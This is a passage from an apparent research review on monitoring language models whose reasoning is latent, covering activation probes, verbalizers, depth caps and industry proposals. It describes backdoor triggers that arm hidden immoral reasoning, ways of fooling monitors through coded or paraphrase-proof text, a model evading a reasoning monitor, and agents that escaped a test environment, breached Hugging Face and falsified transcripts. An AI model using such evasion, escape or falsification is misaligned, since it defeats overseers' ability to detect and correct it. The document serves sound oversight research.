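Karvonen and colleagues, Dilgren and Wiegreffe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues all tested their methods on text models. The logit lens should be the easiest method to transfer to a speech model like Moshi, because Moshi has an output layer for its text stream. It might show which words Moshi was about to output, but probably not why it used a particular tone. An autoencoder would need written descriptions of sound for the first stage of its training. Researchers could then test whether its descriptions change between recordings of the same words in different tones.

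The computation required is an obstacle for text and speech alike. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing CODI's six thoughts would take about 3,000 tokens, while the written solutions they replace are about 25 tokens long. Doing this for every answer would make little sense, so an operator would have to choose which ones to examine. However, developers may not need a new autoencoder after every small update to a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that existing autoencoders also work on lightly retrained versions of a model, with little loss in FVE.

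Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that methods for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is pursuing this work partly because Claude Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning.

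For now, verbalizers seem most useful for suggesting explanations that people can confirm in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Anthropic's researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

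## Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to estimate a single number from a model's activations, such as the probability that the model is relying on a hint it hasn't mentioned. For many monitoring purposes, that number is enough without a description of the hidden state. A probe produces no words, so it can in principle detect a property that no short phrase describes. But it detects only the property its developers chose, and they need examples of that property to train it.

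### From activations to a score

The simplest probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and training has produced the weights (1.5, −1) and the constant −1. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 73%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

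A real state has thousands of numbers, but applying a probe to it still takes far less computation than running a second language model as a text monitor. Researchers first used probes to find out what information each layer of a network holds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how later work turned probes into safety monitors, partly because they need so little computation.

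A model produces a state at every position and in every layer, so a probe has to combine many of them. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, use attention pooling for the positions. In each layer, the probe calculates two numbers for every position i from two learned sets of weights. The query score q<sub>i</sub> determines how much the position counts, and the value v<sub>i</sub> is the evidence it contributes:

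layer score = Σ<sub>i</sub> softmax(q)<sub>i</sub> × v<sub>i</sub>

If the query scores at three positions are 0, 0 and 3, the third position receives 91% of the weight. If the values are −1, 0.5 and 2, the layer score is about 1.8, while a plain average would be 0.5. One revealing word can therefore strongly affect the score, even in a long text. The probe then multiplies each layer's score by another learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid. This way of combining layers comes from *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026).

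### How researchers make a probe

Building a probe starts with labelled examples. For a probe that detects answers that depend on a hint, researchers can ask a model each question with and without the hint and label the cases where the answer changed. Bad labels are easy to miss. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a looped model would solve a problem. On one set of school mathematics problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers in a readable format were correct. Many of the original "wrong" answers had been cut off by the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would partly have learned to predict long answers.

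A program runs the model on the examples and saves its activations, which have to line up with the labels. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) studies a model that produces one state for every 640 measurements of a sound wave. The program stops if the number of states is wrong, because every label could then be matched to the wrong slice of sound. The researchers also left out written instructions such as "Listen to this audio", because attention would have carried information from the instruction into the states for the sound, and the probe might have detected that information instead.

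Training then adjusts the weights until the probe gives high scores to examples with the property and low scores to the rest. The test examples have to be independent of the training examples. In Kirin's earlier work, several examples came from the same source item, and a random split put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, which inflated the results. Splitting by question solved this. As a further safeguard, *Inside the Loop* (2026) trains a second probe on shuffled labels and counts only the accuracy that the real probe gains over it.

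A probe needs a threshold to raise alarms, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases of falsification. With a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

A threshold that works on one dataset can also fail on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on a separate set of prompts, probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. The last step is therefore to test the probe on new kinds of data, and an operator should repeat this test on traffic from its own service.

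### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate questions, and only an intervention can answer the second. *Inside the Loop*, for example, replaced a model's states with those from a different prompt to check whether the model relied on them.

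In looped models, a probe can detect harmful requests before that information is fully aligned with the direction linked to refusal. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) tested three models of the Ouro family. After one loop, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.960 to 0.982, nearly as well as after all the loops. The direction linked to refusal at full depth separated these early states less well, with an AUROC of 0.880 to 0.966.

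*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in six models that take speech as input. When spoken attacks had succeeded in getting unsafe answers, probes on the middle and later layers could still tell these requests from harmless ones, although the models' probability of starting a refusal stayed close to zero. If the harmful and harmless recordings came from different collections, as they did when the researchers trained their defence, the probes may partly have detected how the recordings were made. But if the result holds, a monitor could use a probe to stop requests that the model fails to refuse.

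The same difference can also cause false alarms. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. In two of three models, a probe recovered the hinted option from the activations at the end of the reasoning in more than 86% of cases. Accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the hint. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it detected a hint would therefore flag many answers that the hint had not influenced. To address this, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint.

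### The same model with and without readable reasoning

Ferreira and colleagues provide the most direct test of how much a monitor loses when reasoning becomes latent. They compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning first, and two reasoned in six continuous thoughts, using CODI and SIM-CoT. All four solved school mathematics problems from GSM8k and answered multiple-choice commonsense questions from ECQA.

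The monitors had to detect hint-reliance. In the hinted version of a question, the user suggested an answer and asked what the model thought. A case counted as hint-reliant if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The suggested answer was always correct. The latent models rarely reach a particular wrong answer on their own, so with wrong hints a monitor could have detected reliance just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

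At first, the latent models did not exploit the hints. CODI's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user supplied the right answer. The researchers therefore trained all four versions further on questions with and without hints. Afterwards, every version got more than 93% of the hinted questions right, and its accuracy without hints hardly changed. The researchers saved copies of the models throughout this training and averaged the monitors' results over them, so the comparison covers models that rely on hints to different degrees.

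The table shows AUROC for three monitors. The first is a language model trained to detect reliance on a hint from the question and the visible output. The second also receives the words that the logit lens finds in the latent thoughts. The third is a probe on the activations at the answer, trained on only about 1,500 mathematics examples or 1,100 common-sense ones. None of the monitors was given the model's answer without the hint. The first figure in each cell is for the dataset that the training examples came from, and the second is for a dataset not used in training. The first figure was calculated from the average change that Ferreira and colleagues report.

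| Task | Version | Visible text | Text and logit lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Direct answer | 0.87 → 0.87 | – | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Mathematics | Written reasoning | 0.92 → 0.89 | – | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Mathematics | CODI | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| Mathematics | SIM-CoT | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Common sense | Direct answer | 0.71 → 0.67 | – | 0.94 → 0.88 |
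| Common sense | Written reasoning | 0.68 → 0.64 | – | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Common sense | CODI | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Common sense | SIM-CoT | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

On familiar mathematics problems, the probe did about equally well with all four versions. The text monitor did clearly better with written reasoning than with the latent versions, because when the model relied on a hint, its answer often contradicted its written calculation. In one case, the calculation ended at 80 but the model answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculated number in 79% of hint-reliant cases, compared with 4% of the others.

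Contradictions were rarer in the common-sense questions, where a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option. The chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others. To check whether the rarity of contradictions explained the text monitor's low score, the researchers replaced the reasoning in each hint-reliant case with reasoning from another question chosen at random. This forced a contradiction, and the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

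Adding the logit lens output brought the text monitor close to its score on written reasoning in mathematics, because the decoded words often included numbers from the calculation. It didn't help on common-sense questions, where the output was mostly unreadable fragments. Adding the output of SIM-CoT's decoder gave an AUROC of about 0.83 in mathematics and 0.80 in common sense, barely above the scores with the visible text alone. The decoder's equations looked correct individually but often repeated themselves or made no sense together. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the decoder produced six variations on people going on vacation in a house. Training that ties each thought to a written step therefore didn't make hint-reliance easier to detect here.

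Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is latent. The results on familiar data mostly support this, but those in the last column of the table support it less. When the common-sense questions came from a different dataset, about social situations, the probe's score fell by 0.17 on CODI and 0.25 on SIM-CoT, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 on the other two versions. The SIM-CoT probe scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing, which an operator who had tested it only on familiar questions would not have expected.

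It's also unclear what the monitors learned to detect. A model that nearly always follows a correct hint is hint-reliant on almost exactly the questions it would get wrong without the hint. A monitor can then do well by recognising questions that are too hard for the model, without any evidence of how the model used the hint. This would help explain why the text monitor reached 0.87 on the version that answers directly, where it had only the hinted question and the answer.

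Live monitoring would ideally detect reliance on a hint before the model answers. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning, the probe usually did better than the text monitor on latent mathematics reasoning, while the text monitor usually did better on written reasoning. Scores were generally lower on the common-sense questions. The researchers suggest that one reason is that latent models can answer such questions without their thoughts, as earlier studies found. They also note that they tested only one small base model, two latent methods and one type of hint, and that they had to train the behaviour into the models.

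### Influences missing from written reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin studied somewhat larger models, with four to eight billion parameters, which wrote out their reasoning. The hints were an expert's opinion, an earlier answer by the model, or a tag in the question's formatting. A keyword filter removed every case where the reasoning mentioned the hint, so the remaining text showed little sign of it.

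At the end of the reasoning, the probe was better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that received the full text, at telling which answers depended on the hint. A probe applied before the monitored model had written its first word did about as well as GPT-5 nano. This early probe had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 on the harder task of predicting, among all hinted questions, when the model would follow the hint. A system could use this prediction to remove the hint and start again before the model does any reasoning.

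But a probe's accuracy can depend on when it is applied during the reasoning. In one test with Qwen3-8B, a probe on a middle layer identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end. Midway through the reasoning, its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, so checking only there would have revealed almost nothing.

The comparison with GPT-5 nano probably makes the probes look better than they are, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5 nano received only instructions. In Kirin's experiments, a language model trained on the same text predicted correct answers about as well as a probe did. Researchers should give the text monitor the same training before concluding that activations contain more information than the text.

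### Misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts

A model that plans harm in its latent thoughts and then gives a harmless answer is a harder test, because neither its reasoning nor its answer reveals the plan. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) built an artificial version of this by training GPT-2 with Coconut's staged method on social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee also added two trigger tokens. The first was meant to make the latent reasoning immoral, and the second let that reasoning affect the answer.

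As intended, the model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time without triggers, 91.7% with only the first and 93.8% with only the second, but 12.4% with both. Ramjee calls the model "armed" when adding the second trigger would make it give an immoral answer. This definition lets researchers assign labels without interpreting the model's thoughts.

Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, which lead to different answers. Ramjee then tested the probes on distinguishing prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with neither, which nearly always lead to the same kind of answer. The AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 for the first of six latent thoughts to 0.651 for the last. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral early on and then suppressing it, and therefore suggests that monitors concentrate on the early thoughts.

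A simpler possible explanation is that the probes learned to detect a trace of the first trigger rather than any immoral reasoning, since that token was the only difference between the two groups of prompts in both training and testing. Such a trace would naturally fade over the six thoughts. A third trigger with no effect on behaviour would have been a useful control. The model also might not need its thoughts to respond to the triggers, since attention gives it direct access to both tokens when it answers. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing Coconut's thoughts barely changed its answers. Ramjee's experiment shows that a probe can detect a hidden state of readiness when the model's answer looks normal, but it is weak evidence that the probe detects a plan.

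### Looped models

A looped model produces a new set of states for each token after every loop, so a probe can examine the same token several times. Kirin used these states from a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. In one experiment, a probe on an early layer had to pick the best of several finished answers. Guessing would be correct 28% of the time, and the probe was correct 40% of the time with states from the first loop, 56% with the second and 63% with the third.

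Kirin also tested whether a probe can predict early that an answer will be wrong. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning on a logic task, before the model had stated any answer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But a probe can do well on this test by recognising hard questions, the same problem that affects the hint experiments. On a second set of questions, simple facts about each question plus the model's confidence predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Kirin therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty can't help, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. So the probe detected something besides difficulty, at least on this task.

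The best loop for monitoring may depend on the property being monitored. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) studied eight looped models without using probes. In six of them, 76 to 89% of the tokens were already final after the first loop, and the later loops mostly increased the model's confidence in them. Huginn was the clearest exception, and its predicted token often changed over many loops. A probe on the last loop could therefore read the state long after the model has settled on a token, while the information a probe needs may be only faintly present in the first loop. Probes take little enough compute to run on every loop, which would avoid having to choose one.

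### Speech models

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tests whether speech models detect mild frustration in a user's voice. A synthetic speaker read each of 353 tasks in both a neutral and a frustrated voice, using the same words. People who listened to excerpts judged the voice correctly in 65.3% of cases. Eight models almost never reported frustration when the wording was neutral.

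Luo and colleagues could examine the activations of only two of these models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, because the other six were proprietary. The probe received two recordings of the same task and had to pick the frustrated one. The frustrated recordings were usually shorter, so the researchers balanced the score so that length didn't help. In the middle of the network that first processes the sound, the probe was right 67% of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni and 69% for MiMo-Audio. At the point where the models answered, its accuracy fell to 61% and 54%, and the 54% could be due to chance.

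MiMo-Audio converts sound into audio tokens with eight codebooks, and the probe's accuracy after that step was only 55%. Apparently, the conversion discarded most of the information about frustration before the tokens reached the language model.

A simple classifier using 18 acoustic measurements, which an operator could run on the recording, was also right 67% of the time. For monitoring a user's tone, a probe therefore seems no better than a classifier that needs no access to the model. A probe is mainly useful for showing how much the tone affects the model's decisions.

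Speech models can also represent information at a layer without using it there. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests reduced the model's tendency to refuse. The reduction was largest when the direction was removed in the middle to late layers of the language model, and removing it where the audio enters had little effect. A probe meant to predict refusals should probably go in the middle to late layers too.

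These findings all concern how a model processes what the user says. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tested whether a probe can detect a hidden plan when the model's own speech sounds harmless, the case that transcripts and audio classifiers miss.

### Labels when nobody can read the reasoning

The most serious objection to using probes on latent reasoners is that probes need labels for reasoning that nobody can read. Labeling is difficult even for text models, because calling a statement deceptive requires knowing what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that models that deceive strategically still mostly state their intention in their reasoning, so researchers can find examples by reading it. They would lose this source of labels if the model reasoned in continuous thoughts.

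Labels based on behaviour are the best available answer. Ferreira and colleagues, Mirtaheri and Belkin, and Ramjee all changed something in the prompt and labelled each case by how the model's answer changed. This method works for any property that affects behaviour under conditions the researchers can create. It doesn't work for a plan that the model would act on only in circumstances the researchers haven't thought of.

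Researchers could also use models that can reason either in text or in latent space, such as CODI. They could label a case by reading the model's written reasoning, then train a probe on the model's activations when it reasons about the same case in latent space. But the model may reason differently in the two modes, and researchers would have to check whether it does before trusting the labels.

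A probe also works only if the property it detects produces similar activations from one case to the next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* asks whether any consistent mechanism is active whenever a model deceives. If models deceive through many unrelated mechanisms, a probe trained on some of them could miss the others, even if its training labels are accurate.

### Small models, artificial behaviour and access

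Most of the evidence on latent reasoning comes from very small models. Ramjee's model has 124 million parameters, and the one used by Ferreira and colleagues has one billion. Wang and colleagues note that the looped models available to outside researchers are also few and small. Size alone is probably not an obstacle to probes, since *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* used them on ordinary reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Google has developed them for Gemini. But that doesn't mean probes would work on a large model that reasons in continuous thoughts.

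The artificial behaviour is a bigger concern. Researchers trained these models to rely on hints and to reason immorally, which may produce an unusually simple signal. Some evidence from models that reason in text is encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a wide variety of falsehoods and reports that they were highly effective on models that lied about a hidden goal, where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. Variety in the training examples may therefore matter more than the type of probe.

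Outsiders usually can't use probes on commercial models because companies don't give them the activations. *AgentDecept* partly gets around this by having an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process records of what Gemini agents wrote and did, then applying a probe to that model's activations. The AUROC of 0.979 comes from this setup. However, this method captures only what another model can gather from the record, so it can't recover reasoning that never appeared there.

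In practice, the developer has to run the probes on a latent reasoner or give an outside body such as AISI access to the activations. The probes may be fairly easy to maintain. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on a base model separated harmful from harmless requests about as well on two later versions as on the base model, although the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. The developer would still have to repeat the tests after each round of training, because detection can weaken when training puts pressure on a model's internal states.

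## Requiring a text step in systems that could do without one

Verbalizers and probes are meant to recover information from a model that works without words. A developer can instead build the system so that its reasoning or decisions have to pass through words. If the model can't use a result until it has written it down, leaving the result out hurts the model's performance as well as the overseer's understanding, whereas an omission from a translation of a hidden state affects only the overseer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, meaning systems that can reason for a long time but only briefly without writing.

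A system can bypass its text step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* mentions a recent design, the full-bandwidth transformer, that writes words and passes on hidden states alongside them. The words can also turn into a code. In Redwood's example, a natural language autoencoder turns each final hidden state into a long block of text and then back into a state for the next step. Everything would pass through English, but if the blocks were long enough to rebuild the states almost perfectly, the system would work like one that feeds hidden states straight back. Its developer could then delete the text as a "performance optimization".

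### Written steps between bursts of latent reasoning

A model could reason in a short burst of continuous thoughts, write down a conclusion, and then start the next burst. An overseer would see the conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. This may not limit the model much unless the earlier thoughts are removed, because attention can still reach them. The second burst could continue where the first one stopped and ignore the written conclusion.

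In the 80-layer model from the depth calculations, with six thoughts per burst, the first burst passes through 560 layers before the model writes a word. If the thoughts stay in memory, each further burst adds 480 layers, so after ten bursts the chain is 4,880 layers long, even though the model writes readable sentences between bursts. To keep the chain from exceeding 560 layers, the system has to delete the thoughts after each written step. It also has to recompute the hidden states of the written words from the text alone, because those words attended to the thoughts and may carry some of their content.

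When the thoughts are deleted, the model keeps only what it wrote, so training would reward it for packing more into each sentence, perhaps in a form that people can't read. Redwood discusses a test for this, in which a second program rewrites the reasoning in other words and scrambles anything without a clear meaning, such as an unexplained 20-digit number. If the model performs about as well afterwards, it probably doesn't depend on hidden content. The program has to rewrite often, because a model could otherwise reason in coded language for a while and then state its conclusion plainly.

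It isn't clear how well current models would do on this test. Rewording can moderately reduce performance, for instance by removing words that express doubt. But Anthropic found that a base model learned about as much from paraphrased reasoning by a Mythos model as from the original. A developer could also beat the test by training a small network to embed arbitrary data in sentences whose meaning survives paraphrasing. Those sentences would have nothing to do with what the model was computing.

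### A limit on opaque serial depth

One or more developers could cap a model's depth and leave the rest of its internal design open. Suppose the cap were 34,000 of Redwood's steps, twice the depth of the deepest open-weight models that reason in text. The 80-layer model could then run 60 of its layers four times, which takes 22,360 steps, but it couldn't use six continuous thoughts, which take 48,160. The cap would apply before anyone spent money on training, unlike a test of monitorability.

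The cap only works if people agree on which points are readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* shows how far apart two answers can be for a single model. Even with an agreed definition, a model can comply while its text becomes less useful:

- Training can teach a model to do several written steps in a single pass. This shortens the text without adding any depth.
- Agents that share parts of their attention memory can exchange information unseen while adding little to the depth of the whole system.
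- A shallow model can learn from the outputs of a deep one. Redwood worries that it could pick up skills it would never have developed under monitoring, such as hiding messages in its reasoning.

Redwood also considered capping the number of bits a model can pass from one step to the next. That rule would be easier to define and would exclude continuous thoughts. But it would allow a model that reasons in a small set of invented symbols, which nobody can read either.

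### A voice model that has to hand over its decisions

GPT-Live's voice model decides when to consult a text model. A stricter design would remove this choice by giving the voice model no tools, so that only a text model could issue a refund, change a booking or open an account. The text model would work from an independent transcript of the call and write out its reasoning before acting.

Suppose the voice model sends the reasoner "Customer verified and eligible, please refund €400", and the reasoner approves. The voice model has then made the decision, and the reasoner has only documented it. An operator could test for this by sending requests that should fail, or by removing the supporting facts from genuine ones, and counting how often the reasoner still approves. If it almost never refuses, it probably has little effect on the decisions.

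The design covers a voice model's actions much better than what it says, since the model can persuade a caller to move their savings to a fraudster without using any tools. The operator could also require a hand-over for sensitive topics, but someone would have to list the topics, and some part of the system would have to recognise them before the voice model answers.

### Slots that report set properties

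A developer could also leave the reasoning latent and reserve a few positions for fixed reports. The developer would train the model to report in one position which tool it intends to use, in another whether it is relying on a hint, and in a third whether it thinks it is being tested. A small decoder would turn each report into words. Unlike a chain of thought, these reports could only answer questions that somebody thought to ask. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, mentions OpenAI's related work on "confessions" as an example of training monitors that have direct access to a network's internals.

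Of the four designs, this one most easily becomes a formality. The rest of the model doesn't need the slots, so it can plan elsewhere and fill them with whatever training rewarded. For slots that name a tool, a developer can prevent this by having a program give the model access only to that tool. No equivalent check exists for slots that state a belief, such as a suspicion of being tested. The training also needs true labels, which are as hard to get as they are for probes.

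Taylor and colleagues at AISI recommend keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. For a model with slots, one such source could be a probe that the developer never trains against. If the probe's results start to contradict the slot's contents, those contents are probably no longer accurate.

### The argument for keeping text

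The case for readable reasoning depends on four premises:

1. Dangerous plans need long reasoning.
2. A model has to write long reasoning down.
3. People and monitors can understand what it writes.
4. Monitors actually read it.

**Dangerous plans need long reasoning.** Redwood's examples include running copies of a model inside a company without permission, and behaving well in training in order to gain power later. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but it eventually has to develop one of them, find its weak points and revise it. The best objection is that the plan can come from elsewhere, such as a web page or another agent. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that a step-by-step guide made GPT-6 Astra considerably better at one of OpenAI's sabotage tests. But a guide usually reaches the model as text, which an input monitor can read, and the model still has to act. Even with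 the guide, Astra mostly failed to get past close monitoring of its actions.

The premise that a model has to write long reasoning down gets weaker as models solve longer problems without writing. A model could also write out the innocent parts of a plan and leave out only the purpose. *Astra is hard to monitor* illustrates this with a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use it to record train times and prices, as long as it never mentions the revolution.

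The reply is that a model carrying out a plan with many dependent steps keeps returning to the plan's purpose. OpenAI gave Astra hidden mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. In a test with a guide, Astra reliably evaded a monitor that read its reasoning up to about 10,000 tokens, and much less often beyond that. Neither result is conclusive, because the first monitor had been told to look for unrelated mathematics, and a model can do a lot of work in 10,000 tokens.

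**People and monitors can understand what the model writes.** A model with as much control over its written reasoning as Astra could presumably also write it in a secret code. It would have to settle on a code it could decode later without writing down the key. OpenAI found no sign of this in Astra, and frequent paraphrasing would break most codes. Paraphrasing wouldn't break a consistent change of meaning, such as using "good" to mean "bad", but Redwood thinks a model is unlikely to find a sophisticated system of that kind by chance.

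A text step helps with monitoring only if a monitor reads the text. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor wasn't running at the time. The company's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

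That is a failure of practice, and it is easy to correct. Afterwards, Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events from about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt, who took part, says latent reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation. But the agents had also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A text step therefore needs a log that the agents can't edit.

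The second premise is most at risk. A required text step keeps hidden states from replacing the text, but it doesn't stop the text from becoming less informative, because better base models need to write less in any design. Pachocki also points out that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too.

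### Speed, price and conversation

Continuous thoughts are currently competitive with written reasoning only on fairly easy problems, so a developer who requires text for difficult tasks gives up little performance. That will change if latent methods improve on hard problems. Developers will then face the most pressure to drop the text on difficult tasks, which are the ones overseers care about most.

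The checks that keep the text meaningful also add computation. Each time a program paraphrases the reasoning or deletes latent thoughts, the model has to process the changed text again instead of reusing its stored results. Redwood expects frequent paraphrasing to make a model much more expensive to run, and would reserve it for important security work or for models that monitor other models.

In a voice system, a reasoner that writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens a second adds a three-second pause, which is long for a conversation. A voice model that had to wait for approval could keep talking in the meantime, as GPT-Live does, but it couldn't commit to anything, and hearing "let me check that" before every answer about medicine would soon get tiresome. The operator also has to pay for two models. The information that a caller is crying reaches the reasoner only if the voice model writes it down,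 although a monitor could then read that note too.

A company that keeps its models readable bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Most of the disagreement about what developers should do comes from this problem.

### How much readable reasoning to give up

Some researchers think no developer should trade readable reasoning for performance. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", and wants companies to commit to preventing it. Korbak did not count Astra as such a model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to collectively rule out the most dangerous forms of training. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, asked Pachocki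 to lead work on an industry-wide standard because "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

A strict version of this position is hard to apply, because almost any improvement in a model reduces how much it has to write. The position works better as a ban on particular designs, such as unlimited recurrence through hidden states, than as a ban on any loss of monitorability.

Others accept small increases in depth if somebody measures them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is "not too worried" about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but very worried about a gradual slide towards many loops. OpenAI's position is similar. In Astra's system card, the company promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't say what the limit is. Rob Miles,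 who makes educational videos about AI safety, predicted that OpenAI would keep increasing depth because the slope has "no clear fence". His prediction is hard to disprove without a published limit.

A third group expects access to a model's internals to replace the text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI calls readable reasoning "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" because it is so fragile, and wants work on making models legible to go far beyond it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicts that within a year, monitors based on interpretability will be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitors. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that even if readable reasoning will eventually fail, that is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. Greenblatt doesn't expect strong, working interpretability within a year, but says monitors based on it could still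 outperform chain-of-thought monitors if written reasoning lost nearly all its value.

The Hugging Face investigation supports Shavit and Greenblatt. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51 pages and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. Nobody seems to have examined the agents' internals, either during the breach or afterwards. A company that wants to drop text now should first show that an internal monitor would have caught what the written reasoning revealed in a case like this one, even though Achiam may well be right that text won't last. Pachocki plans to combine internal monitoring with monitoring of written reasoning.

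### What researchers and industry have proposed

The following proposals are not binding. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a brief recommending four norms. Developers should publish evaluations of monitorability and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. "All else equal", they should also avoid training the chain of thought to look nice, and should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight.

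The brief adds that other considerations may override several of these recommendations. It also doesn't recommend that companies publish the reasoning itself, because public attention might tempt them to clean it up. The architectural norm is almost impossible to violate because it applies only "all else equal," and a company that adds loops can always say that all else wasn't equal because the new model was better.

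Taylor and colleagues' report for AISI followed in May. Besides keeping some evidence out of training, it recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory "where possible", keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour, use several kinds of monitoring at once, and develop fallbacks. Its most practical recommendation may be that a company whose safety case relies on a model being unable to do much without writing should estimate how long that will remain true, so that people notice when the argument no longer holds.

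Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is the most specific. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. For these models, developers would:

- report the range of opaque serial depths, preferably as multiples of the depth of a known open-weight model, and disclose whether agents communicate or store memories in hidden states;
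- share their evidence on monitorability about every six months and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests;
- publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, with a rough idea of how much they invest in architectures that could reduce it.

The outside experts wouldn't need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the experts. In the tests, the model would first be told to carry out a hidden task without alerting the monitor, and then be trained to do so, since it might deliberately fail when only told to. Such a report would have let outsiders check Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth.

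The policy analyst Dean W. Ball compared the public argument over Astra to people debating a company's finances on social media instead of reading audited accounts. Ball wants legislation to establish comparable audits, which Redwood's proposal leaves to the companies.

### What the law requires

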